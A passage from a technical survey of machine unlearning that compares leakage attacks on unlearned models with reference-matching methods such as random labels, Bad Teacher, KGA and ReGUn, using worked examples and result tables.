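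Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, measured the leak for six unlearning methods on CIFAR-10. They scored an attack by how often it ranks a removed image above one that the model never saw, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Attacks with access to the outputs of the original and unlearned models scored from 0.51 to 0.73, and those with access to both models' weights scored from 0.64 to 0.94. Bad Teacher, a reference-matching method, had the highest score in both cases, so methods that don't explicitly use the forget set's gradient can leak too. The leak was worse for examples with large gradients in the original model and when the new weights stayed close to the old ones. Unusual examples are therefore at greater risk, as are examples removed with the small updates that developers prefer because they preserve accuracy.

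Some attacks recover the removed data itself. In *federated learning*, several participants train a shared model on their own devices and send only gradients to a central server. *DRAGD* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the server could reconstruct deleted images if it had kept the gradients from before and after the deletion. Publicly available pictures of the same kind, such as faces, improved the reconstructions.

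For language models, *TRACE* (2026) recovered removed text from the two sets of weights without prior knowledge of its content. When the developer had removed eight TOFU texts at a time from a 7-billion-weight model, it fully recovered 90% to 96% of them across six unlearning methods. With 128 removed at a time, it still fully recovered more than 70%. Smaller models leaked less, and so did a model whose weights were hidden but whose output probabilities were available. All these models had trained repeatedly on the texts before removal. In one test, the share of texts fully recovered rose from 51% after four training passes to 84% after six, so text that a model trained on only once, as part of a huge training set, would probably be much harder to recover.

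Reducing the leak without undoing the unlearning is difficult. *TRACE* tested several simple defences:

- Storing the new weights at lower precision made almost no difference.
- Dropping the smallest 99% of the gradient entries at each step reduced the average overlap with the removed text only from 0.88 to 0.82, and the model hardly forgot the text at all.
- Adding noise to the updates lowered the overlap to 0.41 at the strongest setting, but also weakened the forgetting.
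- Further training on retained data helped somewhat, and more so with more data.

Retraining from scratch leaked far less than any approximate method, though not nothing.

The WARP defence instead uses the fact that different weights can give the same predictions. In the small network y = abx, doubling a and halving b leaves every output unchanged. Maheri and colleagues add weight changes that barely affect predictions on the retain set, choosing them to shrink the removed examples' gradients and to move the weights further from their old values. This makes it harder to isolate the forget set's contribution to the difference between the old and new weights. When the attacker could see both sets of weights, the attack score fell from 0.66 to 0.53 for the method that benefited most, but only from 0.94 to 0.91 for Bad Teacher. Accuracy on test images dropped by about one point for one method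 and hardly changed for the others.

None of these studies attacked Reload or Recover-to-Forget. Reload's reset and long final training change many weights for reasons unrelated to the removed data, which probably hides some of the signal. But its stored gradient adds a risk, because anyone who also has the original model and the retain set can repeat the subtraction and recover the removed data's gradient. Newatia and colleagues argue that a gradient summed over a whole dataset is hard to turn back into examples. That argument is good for the stored gradient itself, but weaker for the recovered gradient when only one person has asked for deletion. A developer can lower this risk by replacing the stored gradient after each removal with one computed for the new weights, and by deleting the old model and gradient.

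## Uniform, random and untrained-model targets

Reference matching works on the model's outputs instead of reconstructing gradients. Its simplest targets represent a lack of knowledge: a random label, equal probabilities for every class, or the output of an untrained network.

Graves and colleagues proposed unlearning with random labels in the same 2020 paper that proposed amnesiac unlearning. To remove a class, the developer gives each of its examples a random wrong label and trains the model on the changed dataset for a few iterations. To remove scattered examples, the developer replaces each with a few copies that have random wrong labels.

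The *uniform target* gives each of K classes the probability 1/K. Random labels lead to the same target if the developer draws them from all K classes and redraws them on every pass, because the average loss is then KL(uniform ‖ model) plus a constant. If the developer excludes the true label, the average target is zero for the true class and 1/(K − 1) for each other class. If the developer draws the labels only once, a large network can memorise them and make confident wrong predictions instead of uncertain ones.

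Random labels can also damage unrelated knowledge. *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* (2025) gives the example of relabelling a cat as a car and proposes using the most similar class instead.

### Bad Teacher

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, took their target from an untrained network. Their method, Bad Teacher, uses two teachers and a student. The competent teacher is the original model, and the incompetent one is a network with random weights, whose outputs are usually close to uniform. The student starts as a copy of the original model and minimises

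(1 − u) · KL(competent ‖ student) + u · KL(incompetent ‖ student),

where u is 1 for a removed example and 0 for a retained one. The student therefore imitates the untrained network on the forget set and the original model everywhere else. Training uses the whole forget set and part of the retain set, 30% in most of the experiments, usually for a single pass. It needs no labels and no records of the original training run.

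The same paper introduced the *zero retrain forgetting* (ZRF) score, which evaluates a model M without a retrained one:

ZRF = 1 − average of JS(M(x), incompetent(x)) over the forget set.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. It is symmetric and always finite. The score is 1 when the model's outputs on the forget set are identical to the untrained network's.

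Chundawat and colleagues say the ideal score is that of a retrained model, not 1, and suggest using the score on test data as a stand-in. A model that has forgotten pictures of Boeing aircraft should still call most of them aeroplanes, because it has seen other aeroplanes. But the training target is still the untrained network, so a student that learned it perfectly would score 1.

### The assumption of ignorance

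These targets match retraining only if a model that never saw an example predicts no better than chance on it. *Certifying the Right to Be Forgotten* (2025) states this assumption explicitly: "true forgetting requires maximum uncertainty in predictions". The contract and translation results in the first section are evidence against it.

A three-class example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the original model gives a removed example the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and a retrained model would give it (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), which is less confident but still favours the right class. The table gives the KL divergence from the retrained distribution, in *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms), and the *entropy*, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. The ZRF values are computed with base-2 logarithms, assuming that the untrained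 network's predictions are exactly uniform.

| Model | Probabilities | KL from retrained | Entropy | ZRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Retrained | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 0 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Uniform | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.49 | 1.10 | 1 |

In this example, a model that reaches the uniform target is further from the retrained model than the original model is. Reversing the KL divergence makes the difference larger, with 0.16 for the original model and 0.61 for the uniform one. The result would change if the retrained model were much less certain, so the case for a uniform target depends on how often retrained models are that uncertain.

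*PeriUn* (2026) compared the confidence of original and retrained models on each removed example. When the original model was confident about an example, retraining changed that confidence little. The large changes and most of the new mistakes were on examples the original model had been less sure of. A uniform target is the same for both kinds of example, so it is most wrong for the typical ones, on which the retrained model remains confident.

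### Bad Teacher beside retrained models

In their 2023 conference paper, Chundawat and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones, such as "people" and "vehicles", and then removed one original class from a larger one. The membership figures are the attack's estimated probability that the removed images were in the training data. Each cell lists results for the original network, the retrained network and Bad Teacher, in that order.

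| Network and removed images | Accuracy on them (%) | ZRF | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, rockets | 82 / 3 / 2 | 0.87 / 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.52 / 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, babies | 93 / 82 / 77 | 0.84 / 0.87 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.58 |
| ResNet-18, sea | 97 / 83 / 84 | 0.84 / 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.88 / 0.42 |
| Vision transformer, babies | 96 / 92 / 77 | 0.90 / 0.92 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.91 / 0.14 |

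On ResNet-18, Bad Teacher's accuracy is close to the retrained network's, but its ZRF is too high and its membership-attack score too low. For babies, the retrained network's ZRF is 0.03 above the original's, while Bad Teacher's is 0.11 above the retrained network's. On both ZRF and the membership attack, Bad Teacher is further from the retrained network than the original is, as in the three-class example. Chundawat and colleagues interpret the high ZRF and low attack scores as effective forgetting, but by their own account of the ideal score, these results indicate too much forgetting.

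They also report a JS divergence of only 0.05 between the retrained network and Bad Teacher on the baby images. However, they report an average Euclidean distance of 0.65 between the two networks' output probabilities in the same experiment, which implies an average JS divergence above 0.1. The reported divergences are probably on a different scale, so they should be compared only with one another.

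An experiment on activity recognition is a clearer counterexample to the assumption of ignorance. A network learned to identify six activities, such as walking, from the phone sensors of 30 people. After retraining without one person's data, it still classified 99.1% of that person's recordings correctly, compared with 100% before. People move in similar ways, so data from the other 29 was nearly sufficient. Unlearning with Bad Teacher reduced accuracy on the same recordings to 94.2%, and unlearning with random labels reduced it to 53.0%.

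Bad Teacher did better at forgetting random examples from an epilepsy dataset. Its accuracy on 50 removed recordings was 74%, compared with 70% for retraining and 30% for random labels. In these non-image tests, it was consistently closer to retraining than random labels were. Later comparisons were mixed. It scored better on images in 2026, but its performance collapsed on text.

Using an untrained network as the teacher seems to matter little. With a ResNet-34 student, replacing it with a generator that outputs equal probabilities plus a little noise raised accuracy on removed rockets from 1% to 5%, while retraining gave 4%. Chundawat and colleagues also tried a teacher trained for one pass on half the retain set. The reported JS divergence from the retrained model fell from 0.04 to 0.02 for rockets but rose from 0.04 to 0.08 for mushrooms. A partly trained teacher has learned from some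 of the retained data, so using it relies on a different assumption, and it takes more compute to produce.

### How the retain set resists the target

Bad Teacher's accuracy was 2% on rockets and 77% on babies, and the target cannot explain this difference if it is nearly uniform for both. A likely reason is that the retain set still contained boys, girls, men and women, all labelled "people", and the competent teacher trained the student to keep recognising them. A network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it is hard to make it uncertain about a baby and confident about a small girl.

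In the extreme case, the network cannot distinguish a removed example from its retained neighbours, so it gives them all the same output. Minimising a weighted sum of KL(target ‖ model) terms then makes that output the weighted average of the targets. Suppose the removed example has the uniform target, three retained neighbours have the target (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and all four have equal weight. The output is then (0.82, 0.09, 0.09), which is only 0.03 nats from the retrained distribution in the three-class example. It is this close because the neighbours prevented the model from reaching the uniform target, which was wrong for the removed example.

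So the results depend on the balance between the two terms and on when training stops. In the 2022 appendix, Chundawat and colleagues varied the learning rate in the activity experiment while keeping two passes and 30% of the retain set:

| Learning rate | ZRF on the removed person | Accuracy on the retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.59 | 90.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.72 | 87.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 86.2 |
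| 0.1 | 0.96 | 72.0 |
| Retrained model | About 0.72 | 84.0 |

A learning rate of 0.001 matches retraining, but a developer would need a retrained model or a good stand-in to know that. More passes and more retained data also raised the score. At a fixed number of passes, more retained data means more training steps.

Using the retain set does not always prevent overshooting. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *FaLW* that a method with access only to the forget set tends to push confidence too low because it has no signal for when to stop. They then tested SalUn, which relies on random labels but also uses the retain set. After SalUn unlearned a random 20% of CIFAR-100, the model's probabilities for the true classes were still consistently lower than the retrained model's.

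A large network can also confine the uncertainty to the images being removed. *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition* (Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) trained networks toward uniform outputs on chosen images, and accuracy and confidence stayed high on the most similar test images. This limits the damage to the rest of the model but makes the removed images stand out from similar ones.

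### What the order of the KL divergence changes

Bad Teacher minimises KL(target ‖ model). *WSS-CL* (2025), an image method with a uniform target, uses KL(model ‖ target), as Ashiq and colleagues do. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) describes how the two differ in general. KL(target ‖ model) penalises a model for giving too little probability to classes the target includes, so the model spreads its probability widely. KL(model ‖ target) penalises it for giving probability to classes the target excludes, so the model concentrates on the target's most likely classes.

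With a uniform target, both orders have the same minimum, but they approach it at different speeds. A network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class before converting the scores to probabilities. For the first order, the gradient for a class's logit is the model's probability minus the target's. At (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), this gives 0.65 for the true class. The second order gives

p · (log(p/q) − KL(model ‖ target)),

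where p and q are the model's and the target's probabilities for that class. Here this is only 0.09, about a seventh as large. As the model becomes more certain, the first gradient approaches 2/3 and the second approaches zero. A short run with the second order may therefore leave the best-memorised examples almost unchanged, while the same run with the first overshoots.

KL(model ‖ uniform) equals log K minus the model's entropy, so minimising it is the same as maximising entropy, although *Certifying the Right to Be Forgotten* lists these as two separate aims.

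The order matters more for targets that give the removed class a probability of zero. KL(model ‖ target) is then infinite for a standard classifier, which always gives that class some probability. KL(target ‖ model) stays finite and still lowers the removed class's probability, because matching the target requires moving probability to the other classes. Neither order is best for every task. In an experiment on language models with a different target, *Unilogit* (2025) reports more forgetting with KL(model ‖ target) at the same level of preserved ability.

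### Uncertainty as a mark of removal

An unusually uncertain output can reveal which examples a developer removed. In the three-class example, a retrained model's entropy is 0.61 and the uniform target's is 1.10. If the model's entropy on ordinary unseen examples is also around 0.6, anyone who can query it could pick out the removed examples by their higher entropy. Researchers call this the *Streisand effect*, after Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house drew attention to it.

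*Boundary Unlearning* (2023) removed a class from CIFAR-10 and measured the entropy of the model's predictions on the removed images. Retraining raised the entropy, as expected, but random labels raised it far more. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use such differences in an attack that needs only the altered model. They generate artificial inputs typical of each class and use the entropy of the model's predictions as one way to find the missing class. One version of the attack needs neither the weights nor any training data.

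Some evidence favours random labels. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses the model's outputs to test whether groups of removed examples still resemble training data. With 5% of the data removed, the test classified 79% of the groups as unseen after random labelling and more than 87% after retraining. The membership attack scores were also comparable. But the test measures remaining influence, and a model that is much too uncertain would probably pass it too.

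### When ignorance is the right aim

The main practical argument for these targets is that they require few resources. A developer needs no held-out data and no model of how the removed examples relate to the rest. Chundawat and colleagues report that Bad Teacher was about 70 times faster than retraining and more than twice as fast as random labels. It also lost hardly any accuracy over three successive removals.

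The target can also be right in itself when the developer wants the model to be unable to answer, whatever a retrained model would do. Ashiq and colleagues describe an insurer that downloads a skin-disease classifier and runs it on photographs from public forums. A corrupted photograph makes a harmless birthmark look like melanoma, and the insurer refuses to cover the person. A model retrained without the photograph would probably make the same confident mistake, whereas a uniform output would leave the insurer able only to guess.

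They say that this is not an unlearning algorithm, and that it doesn't matter for their purpose if someone can tell which images are protected. Their loss weights uniformity on the protected images by θ and accuracy on the others by 1 − θ. For a ResNet-50 trained on house numbers with θ = 0.75, the excess of the highest probability over the uniform value, 1/K, fell by more than a factor of three on the protected images, while accuracy on test images fell by only 0.04%. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy on the retained images dropped sharply once θ passed about 0.75.

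For 45,000 retained images and ten classes, the theoretical guarantee that every probability is within 0.1 of uniform requires 1 − θ to be below about one in twenty million. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and far less extreme values worked in the experiments.

The case is less clear when a developer wants to remove a whole class or capability. Uncertainty is a reasonable aim if the model should be useless for identifying something, but usually not if the goal is still to match retraining. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025), networks trained without automobiles classified most automobiles as trucks rather than spreading their guesses evenly.

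### Redistributing the removed class's probability

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 start from the original model's predicted probabilities and reassign only the removed class's share. For example, if the original model rates a picture as 0.90 automobile, 0.09 truck and 0.01 bird, and the developer wants to remove automobiles, these methods reassign only the 0.90.

| How the target shares out the 0.90 | Automobile | Truck | Bird |
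|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| In proportion to the other probabilities | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| In proportion, then tilted toward similar classes | 0 | 0.985 | 0.015 |

*RKLU* (Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni, 2026) used a uniform target and trained on the forget set alone. After unlearning one Tiny ImageNet class, a ResNet-18 classified none of that class's images correctly and kept 66.5% accuracy on the remaining classes, compared with 66.3% for the retrained network. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the remaining classes to 12.9%.

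The method did much worse with scattered examples. Removing 500 random CIFAR-10 images lowered a ResNet-18's test accuracy from 95.3% to 82.5%. A target of zero for the true class makes sense when removing the whole class, but a model retrained without a random set of images would still classify most of them correctly. The target therefore conflicts with the model's correct predictions on similar images.

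Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues start from proportional shares, but found that retrained models favour classes similar to the removed one even more strongly. They therefore multiply each remaining class's probability by exp(β s) and rescale the results to sum to 1, where s is the class's similarity to the removed one, computed from the network's last-layer weights, and β sets the strength of this tilt. They prove that a moderate tilt brings the target closer to the retrained distribution if retrained models do have this bias. The last row of the table assumes β = 10, with s = 0.3 for trucks and 0.1 for birds.

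A small classifier, trained to recognise trucks from the network's truck score, classified 90% of unseen automobiles as trucks when the network was retrained, 84% with the tilted target, 35% with random labels and 7% with SalUn. All these methods can reduce accuracy on automobiles to zero, so accuracy alone would not show this difference. The tilted target was still not equivalent to retraining. A stronger attack, which tries to tell altered networks from retrained ones, was right 71% of the time with the tilted target and 97% with random labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

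Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2026), in *OSR*, change only the model's output, not its weights. Their filter removes the component of each prediction along the average prediction for the removed class, then redistributes that class's remaining probability. On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, the KL divergence between the filtered and retrained outputs was 0.18 on images from the other classes and 1.08 on images from the removed class. Two methods that do change the weights had divergences of 1.66 and 2.13 on the removed class.

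The filter suits a shop that has discontinued a product category and only needs its classifier to stop using the label. It does not erase data, because the original weights still contain everything the model learned from the removed class, and anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter.

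## Matching the gap between models instead of a fixed distribution

Wang and colleagues' *Knowledge Gap Alignment* (KGA) sets a target distance between models, whereas methods that use uniform, random or untrained-model targets set a target output for the removed examples. K-priors inspired KGA, but KGA does not reconstruct a gradient.

### How KGA works

The developer trains two helper models with the same architecture as the original, one on the forget set and one on a small held-out set. The *knowledge gap* between two models that share an architecture but were trained on different data is the distance between their output distributions.

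Before removal, the original model and the forget helper have both trained on the forget set, so their predictions on it should be similar and the gap small. On the held-out set the gap should be larger, because only the held-out helper has trained on those examples. KGA changes the original model until its gap to the forget helper equals this second gap. The loss is

Σ | KL(model(x) ‖ forget helper(x)) − KL(original(z) ‖ held-out helper(z)) | + α Σ KL(model(r) ‖ original(r)),

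where x is a removed example, z a held-out one and r a retained one. (One sentence in the paper swaps the sources of x and z, but its general equation and its algorithm take them from the sets given here.) The second sum is the retain-set term, which keeps the model's predictions on retained examples close to the original ones.

Wang and colleagues match the gap between two models' outputs because this gap can be compared across examples with different labels and features. They reject the simpler method of matching outputs on the removed examples to the original model's outputs on held-out examples, since the two sets may differ in these ways.

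The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train the two helpers. If the forget set is too small to train a usable model, add a small part of the retain set to each helper's data, or start from a pre-trained model.
2. Copy the original model and compute the average difference between the two gaps, G.
3. Draw a batch of random pairs, each with one removed and one held-out example, and compute the first sum.
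4. Draw several batches of retained examples, compute the second sum and update the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, checking the difference at regular intervals. Stop when it is at most σG.

The last step replaces the usual check on validation data, which is hard to arrange because the forget set is part of the unlearning data. Wang and colleagues set both α and σ to 0.1. If the gap starts at 0.05 on the forget set and 0.55 on the held-out set, training would stop once the forget-set gap reached about 0.50.

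The best argument for KGA's condition is symmetry. A retrained model has never seen the forget set, just as the original has never seen the held-out set. If both sets are random samples of the same size from the same source, and the forget set is a small part of the training data, the gap between each model and its helper should be about the same on average. A retrained model should therefore satisfy the condition. The symmetry fails if the forget set is unusual, for example because it contains one person's messages or a whole class.

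### Results on text

Wang and colleagues tested KGA on the contract and translation tasks from the first section and on PersonaChat, where the model writes the next reply in a conversation. They removed 100 examples from each of the first two tasks and ten conversations (about 100 examples) from the third. They compared KGA with retraining, SISA with five shards, Bad Teacher and L-CODEC, the Newton-step method that changes only some of the weights. They ran L-CODEC only on contract classification because it might need changes to work on text generation.

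Each cell in the table shows the score on the forget set, then on test data. *Perplexity* is lower when a model assigns the correct text a higher probability.

| Model | Contracts (F1) | Translation (BLEU) | Conversation (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2 / 96.1 | 47.2 / 29.0 | 15.6 / 30.7 |
| Retrained | 95.5 / 96.2 | 31.5 / 28.6 | 29.5 / 30.8 |
| SISA | 94.6 / 95.5 | 21.6 / 21.3 | 43.1 / 44.2 |
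| L-CODEC | 99.3 / 95.8 | – | – |
| Bad Teacher | 17.1 / 96.0 | 0.00 / 28.1 | about 58,000 / 32.7 |
| KGA | 96.4 / 96.0 | 29.4 / 28.4 | 29.4 / 32.1 |

On translation and conversation, KGA came closest to retraining on both the forget set and the test data. Bad Teacher lost almost all ability on the removed text, while its test scores barely changed. This is consistent with the earlier objection to its target, but Bad Teacher's results on other tasks depended heavily on the learning rate, and a lower one might have done less damage. SISA scored low on both tasks because each of its networks trains on only a fifth of the data. Its scores on removed and unseen text are nearly the same, so the low scores don't indicate that removal failed.

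The contract results are less informative than they look because the forget set has only 100 provisions, so one point of F1 corresponds to roughly one provision. L-CODEC's apparent improvement on the removed provisions, from 98.2 to 99.3, is about one provision, and so is the difference between KGA and retraining. Even the original model is fewer than three points from the retrained one, so this test can show that Bad Teacher does poorly but can hardly rank the others.

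Wang and colleagues also compared output distributions using a measure they call the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their formula averages the KL divergences in the two directions without using a midpoint distribution. Their measure therefore has no upper limit, while the standard one cannot exceed 0.69 nats. Bad Teacher scores 3.69 on the removed provisions. KGA and SISA both score 0.05 and L-CODEC scores 0.06, so this measure also hardly separates those three.

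For the other two tasks, they used the relative difference in perplexity from the retrained model. On the removed conversations, this difference was 0.52, even though KGA's average perplexity was almost identical to the retrained model's (29.4 and 29.5). The perplexities of individual replies must therefore have differed a lot, some higher and some lower, so that the differences cancelled out in the average. On the removed translations, the relative difference was 0.91, slightly worse than SISA's 0.80. Two retrained models would also differ from each other, but KGA's relative differences on test data were only 0.20 and 0.28, about a third as large as on the removed data.

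KGA also had some effect on unrelated text. On the conversation task, 70% of test replies were less likely after KGA than under the original model, compared with 49% after retraining and 72% after Bad Teacher. The effect was smaller in translation, where the figures were 58% for KGA and 51% for retraining.

For a membership inference test, Wang and colleagues trained a small translation model on 30% of the training data. They then trained an attacker to identify which sentences that model had been trained on from its outputs. The table gives the attacker's scores against each of the main models.

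| Model attacked | F1 | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.7 | 0.13 |
| Bad Teacher | 84.1 | 0.13 |
| KGA | 75.6 | 0.18 |
| SISA | 71.0 | 0.23 |
| Retrained | 70.9 | 0.21 |

KGA closed about 72% of the distance in F1 between the original and retrained models, and Bad Teacher closed about 21%. But the attack is crude, and its false negative rate of only 21% against the retrained model suggests that it labels most sentences as training data whether or not the model trained on them. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, 2024) found that a method that succeeds against a basic attack may fail against stronger ones.

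Removing 100 contract provisions took far less time with KGA, Bad Teacher or L-CODEC than with retraining or SISA. KGA also worked on different architectures. It lowered translation quality on test data by 1.1 BLEU for an LSTM (an older recurrent design), 0.6 for the standard transformer and 1.2 for BART (a pre-trained model with 251 million weights).

KGA maintained its performance on new conversations when Wang and colleagues removed up to 200 conversations (about 2,000 examples, or 2.5% of the dataset). Its performance declined when they removed more, while the retrained model's did not. On the removed conversations, KGA stayed fairly close to the retrained model even as more were removed.

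### What a single distance leaves open

Many output distributions can have the same gap, because the gap is a single number. In the three-class example from the previous section, the retrained model gives a removed example the probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). If the forget helper gives (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the gap between the two is 0.32. The prediction (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) has the same gap from the forget helper, although it reverses the order of the two wrong classes.

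How much this matters depends on the helper. With the confident helper above, every distribution with a gap of 0.32 gives the true class a probability between 0.79 and 0.84, so KGA controls the model's confidence fairly tightly and leaves open only how the remaining probability is split between the other classes. If the helper has instead learned nothing and its output is uniform, the gap is log 3 minus the entropy of the model's prediction. For the retrained model, this gap is 0.49. A confidently wrong prediction of (0.05, 0.80, 0.15) has the same gap, because KGA now compares only how uncertain the model is.

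Helper models are most likely to be weak when the forget set is small, so Wang and colleagues suggest adding retained data or starting from a pre-trained model. The confidently wrong answer is also unlikely because KGA starts from the original model, which favours the right class, and the retain-set term limits changes to that model's predictions on similar examples.

A KGA model can still replace a removed word differently than a retrained model does, as an experiment with single words shows. Wang and colleagues removed every translation pair with "sister" on the English side. The retrained model then translated *Schwester*, which can mean either "sister" or "nurse", as "Nurse", while the KGA model translated it as "Girl". After they removed the pairs containing "energy", the retrained model wrote "power crisis" in place of "energy crisis", while the KGA model wrote only "the crisis". Both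 models avoided the removed word in these examples, but these are a few chosen sentences, with no count of how often the two models agreed.

The random pairing also means that the first term of the loss pushes the gap on every removed example toward the median gap on the held-out set, because a sum of absolute differences is smallest at the median. An easy sentence and a hard one get the same target, even though a retrained model would usually still predict the easy one better.

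Wang and colleagues observed something like this when they sorted the translation training set into five groups by the original model's BLEU score and removed 100 sentences from each group in turn. Retraining lowered the scores on the removed sentences. KGA lowered them for the easier groups but raised them for the two hardest. Wang and colleagues suggest that KGA pulls removed examples toward the model's usual performance on unseen data, whatever their difficulty. This fits the form of the loss, but it also means KGA can move the model in the opposite direction from retraining.

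The three-point regression shows how this happens with an outlier. The original model has a weight of 1.286. A helper trained only on the removed point (1, 4), with the same penalty, has a weight of 2, so their predictions at x = 1 differ by 0.714. If the held-out set is the single point (1, 2), its helper has a weight of 1, and the difference is only 0.286. These differences can serve as the gaps because, in a regression with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, equal KL divergences mean equal differences in prediction. KGA therefore has to shrink the gap on the forget set from 0.714 to 0.286. Without the retain-set term, it raises the weight to 1.714, which moves the prediction closer to the removed point, while retraining lowers the weight to 0.833.

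With a held-out point of (1, 1), the weight moves in the right direction, but only to 1.214. One held-out point is far too few for real use, and a larger sample would make the target less erratic. But the weight would still move in the wrong direction if the original model already fits the removed example worse than typical unseen data.

### Costs and later evaluations

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that approximate unlearning cannot guarantee that the removed information is gone. They argue that exact methods take too long for many practical uses, and that an approximate method can still reduce the risk from attacks or the harm from toxic data. They also list the need for a held-out set and two helper models as a limitation, but call this overhead trivial compared with SISA, which must keep the entire training set. This comparison is too favourable to KGA, because KGA's retain-set term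 also uses the remaining training data.

The helper models are a bigger obstacle for language models, since each has the same architecture as the original. *Selective Forgetting* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), published a year after KGA and with the same lead author, calls training the extra models "expensive and impractical for large language models". It adds that KGA's evaluation measures rely on retrained models, which can also require a prohibitive amount of computation. The paper's new method needs no helper models and applies gradient ascent only to the sensitive words in a text.

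Another objection, raised in *Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (He, Sarwar and colleagues, 2025), is that KGA compares outputs and ignores how the model represents examples internally. The paper proposes moving each removed example's representation away from its own class and toward others. The objection is sound in principle, but the paper's experiments do not test KGA, and it counts a lower score on the forget set as better even when that score falls below the retrained model's. On one set of social-media posts with 1% of the data removed, the proposed method scored 32.3 on the forget set, compared with 54.6 for the retrained model.

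*RULER* gives more direct evidence that matching outputs can leave internal differences. It found a mismatch between the outputs and the intermediate layers for five approximate methods, and for Bad Teacher the mismatch appeared on all ten datasets. KGA was not among the five, but its loss does not act directly on the intermediate layers.

The broader benchmark in *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) also left out KGA. It compared 18 methods, including Bad Teacher, on five image datasets and found that fine-tuning on the retain set was a reliable baseline when its settings were well chosen. The KGA experiments did not include this baseline, so they cannot show how much the helpers add beyond fine-tuning.

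KGA has also not been tested on repeated removals. When Grimes and colleagues removed successive 1% portions of CIFAR-10 from an 18-layer network, Bad Teacher's test accuracy quickly fell to the level of random guessing, although Chundawat and colleagues had seen little loss over three removals. A developer using KGA this way would have to train a new forget helper for every request. The altered model from one removal would become the "original" for the next, so any error in its predictions would enter both the target gap and the retain-set term.

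## Targets built from held-out data or predicted retrained outputs

*ReGUn* (Reference-Guided Unlearning), by Mirlach and colleagues, matches outputs on removed examples directly to the original model's outputs on held-out examples, chosen to have the same mix of classes. Wang and colleagues rejected this simpler approach for KGA. A more ambitious approach, *datamodel matching*, predicts what a retrained model would output for each example and trains the model to match that prediction.

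### How ReGUn builds its reference

ReGUn keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a reference and trains a second copy. Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of removed examples and count how many belong to each class.
2. Draw random held-out examples with the same class counts.
3. Run the frozen model on the held-out examples and average its output probabilities into one distribution, q.
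4. Draw a batch of retained examples and update the weights to lower both KL(q ‖ model) on the removed batch and the ordinary loss on the retained batch.

The method's only substantial extra work, compared with other methods that train on both sets, is one pass through the frozen model per step. A developer can avoid this pass by storing the held-out predictions in advance.

Every removed example in a batch gets the same q, which causes a problem when the batch contains several classes. Suppose a batch has one cat and one dog, and the frozen model gives the right class 90% probability on held-out pictures of each. The average is 50% cat and 50% dog, so ReGUn trains the model to predict that split for both pictures, although a retrained model would probably give the right class about 90% for each. If both pictures were cats, q would be 90% cat, which is about right.

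The experiments used random batches of 128 images. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so an image's own class makes up 10.7% of its batch on average, counting the image itself, and every other class makes up 9.9%. Even if the frozen model were perfect on held-out images, the target would therefore give the right class an average probability of only 10.7%. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figure is 1.3%. On balanced data with mixed batches, the target is thus nearly uniform, although Mirlach and colleagues distinguish it from a uniform one.

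### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

Mirlach and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training images from an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and from Swin-T, a vision transformer with 28 million weights, on Tiny-ImageNet. Their main membership attack compares the model's probability for the correct label with the average from four models trained without the forget set. A score of 50 means the attack does no better than guessing. Scores above 50 mean the removed images look like training data, and scores below 50 mean they look less familiar than images the model was not trained on.

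| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy, removed / test (%) | CIFAR-10 attack | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy, removed / test (%) | Tiny-ImageNet attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 / 94.3 | 59.5 | 100.0 / 61.0 | 86.4 |
| Retrained | 94.3 / 93.8 | 50.2 | 59.5 / 59.3 | 50.3 |
| ReGUn | 96.7 / 90.6 | 51.0 | 63.3 / 52.7 | 49.9 |
| Bad Teacher | 98.6 / 90.9 | 51.8 | 61.1 / 55.7 | 28.2 |
| SSD | 100.0 / 94.3 | 59.5 | 98.9 / 55.9 | 84.4 |
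| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 93.4 / 90.2 | 53.9 | 61.5 / 51.0 | 62.4 |

SSD left the CIFAR-10 network essentially unchanged. This is weak evidence about SSD in general, because its designers did not intend it for large random forget sets and the test used their recommended settings without tuning. Bad Teacher came close to retraining on CIFAR-10 but overshot badly on Tiny-ImageNet, where an attacker could identify the removed images by how unfamiliar they looked.

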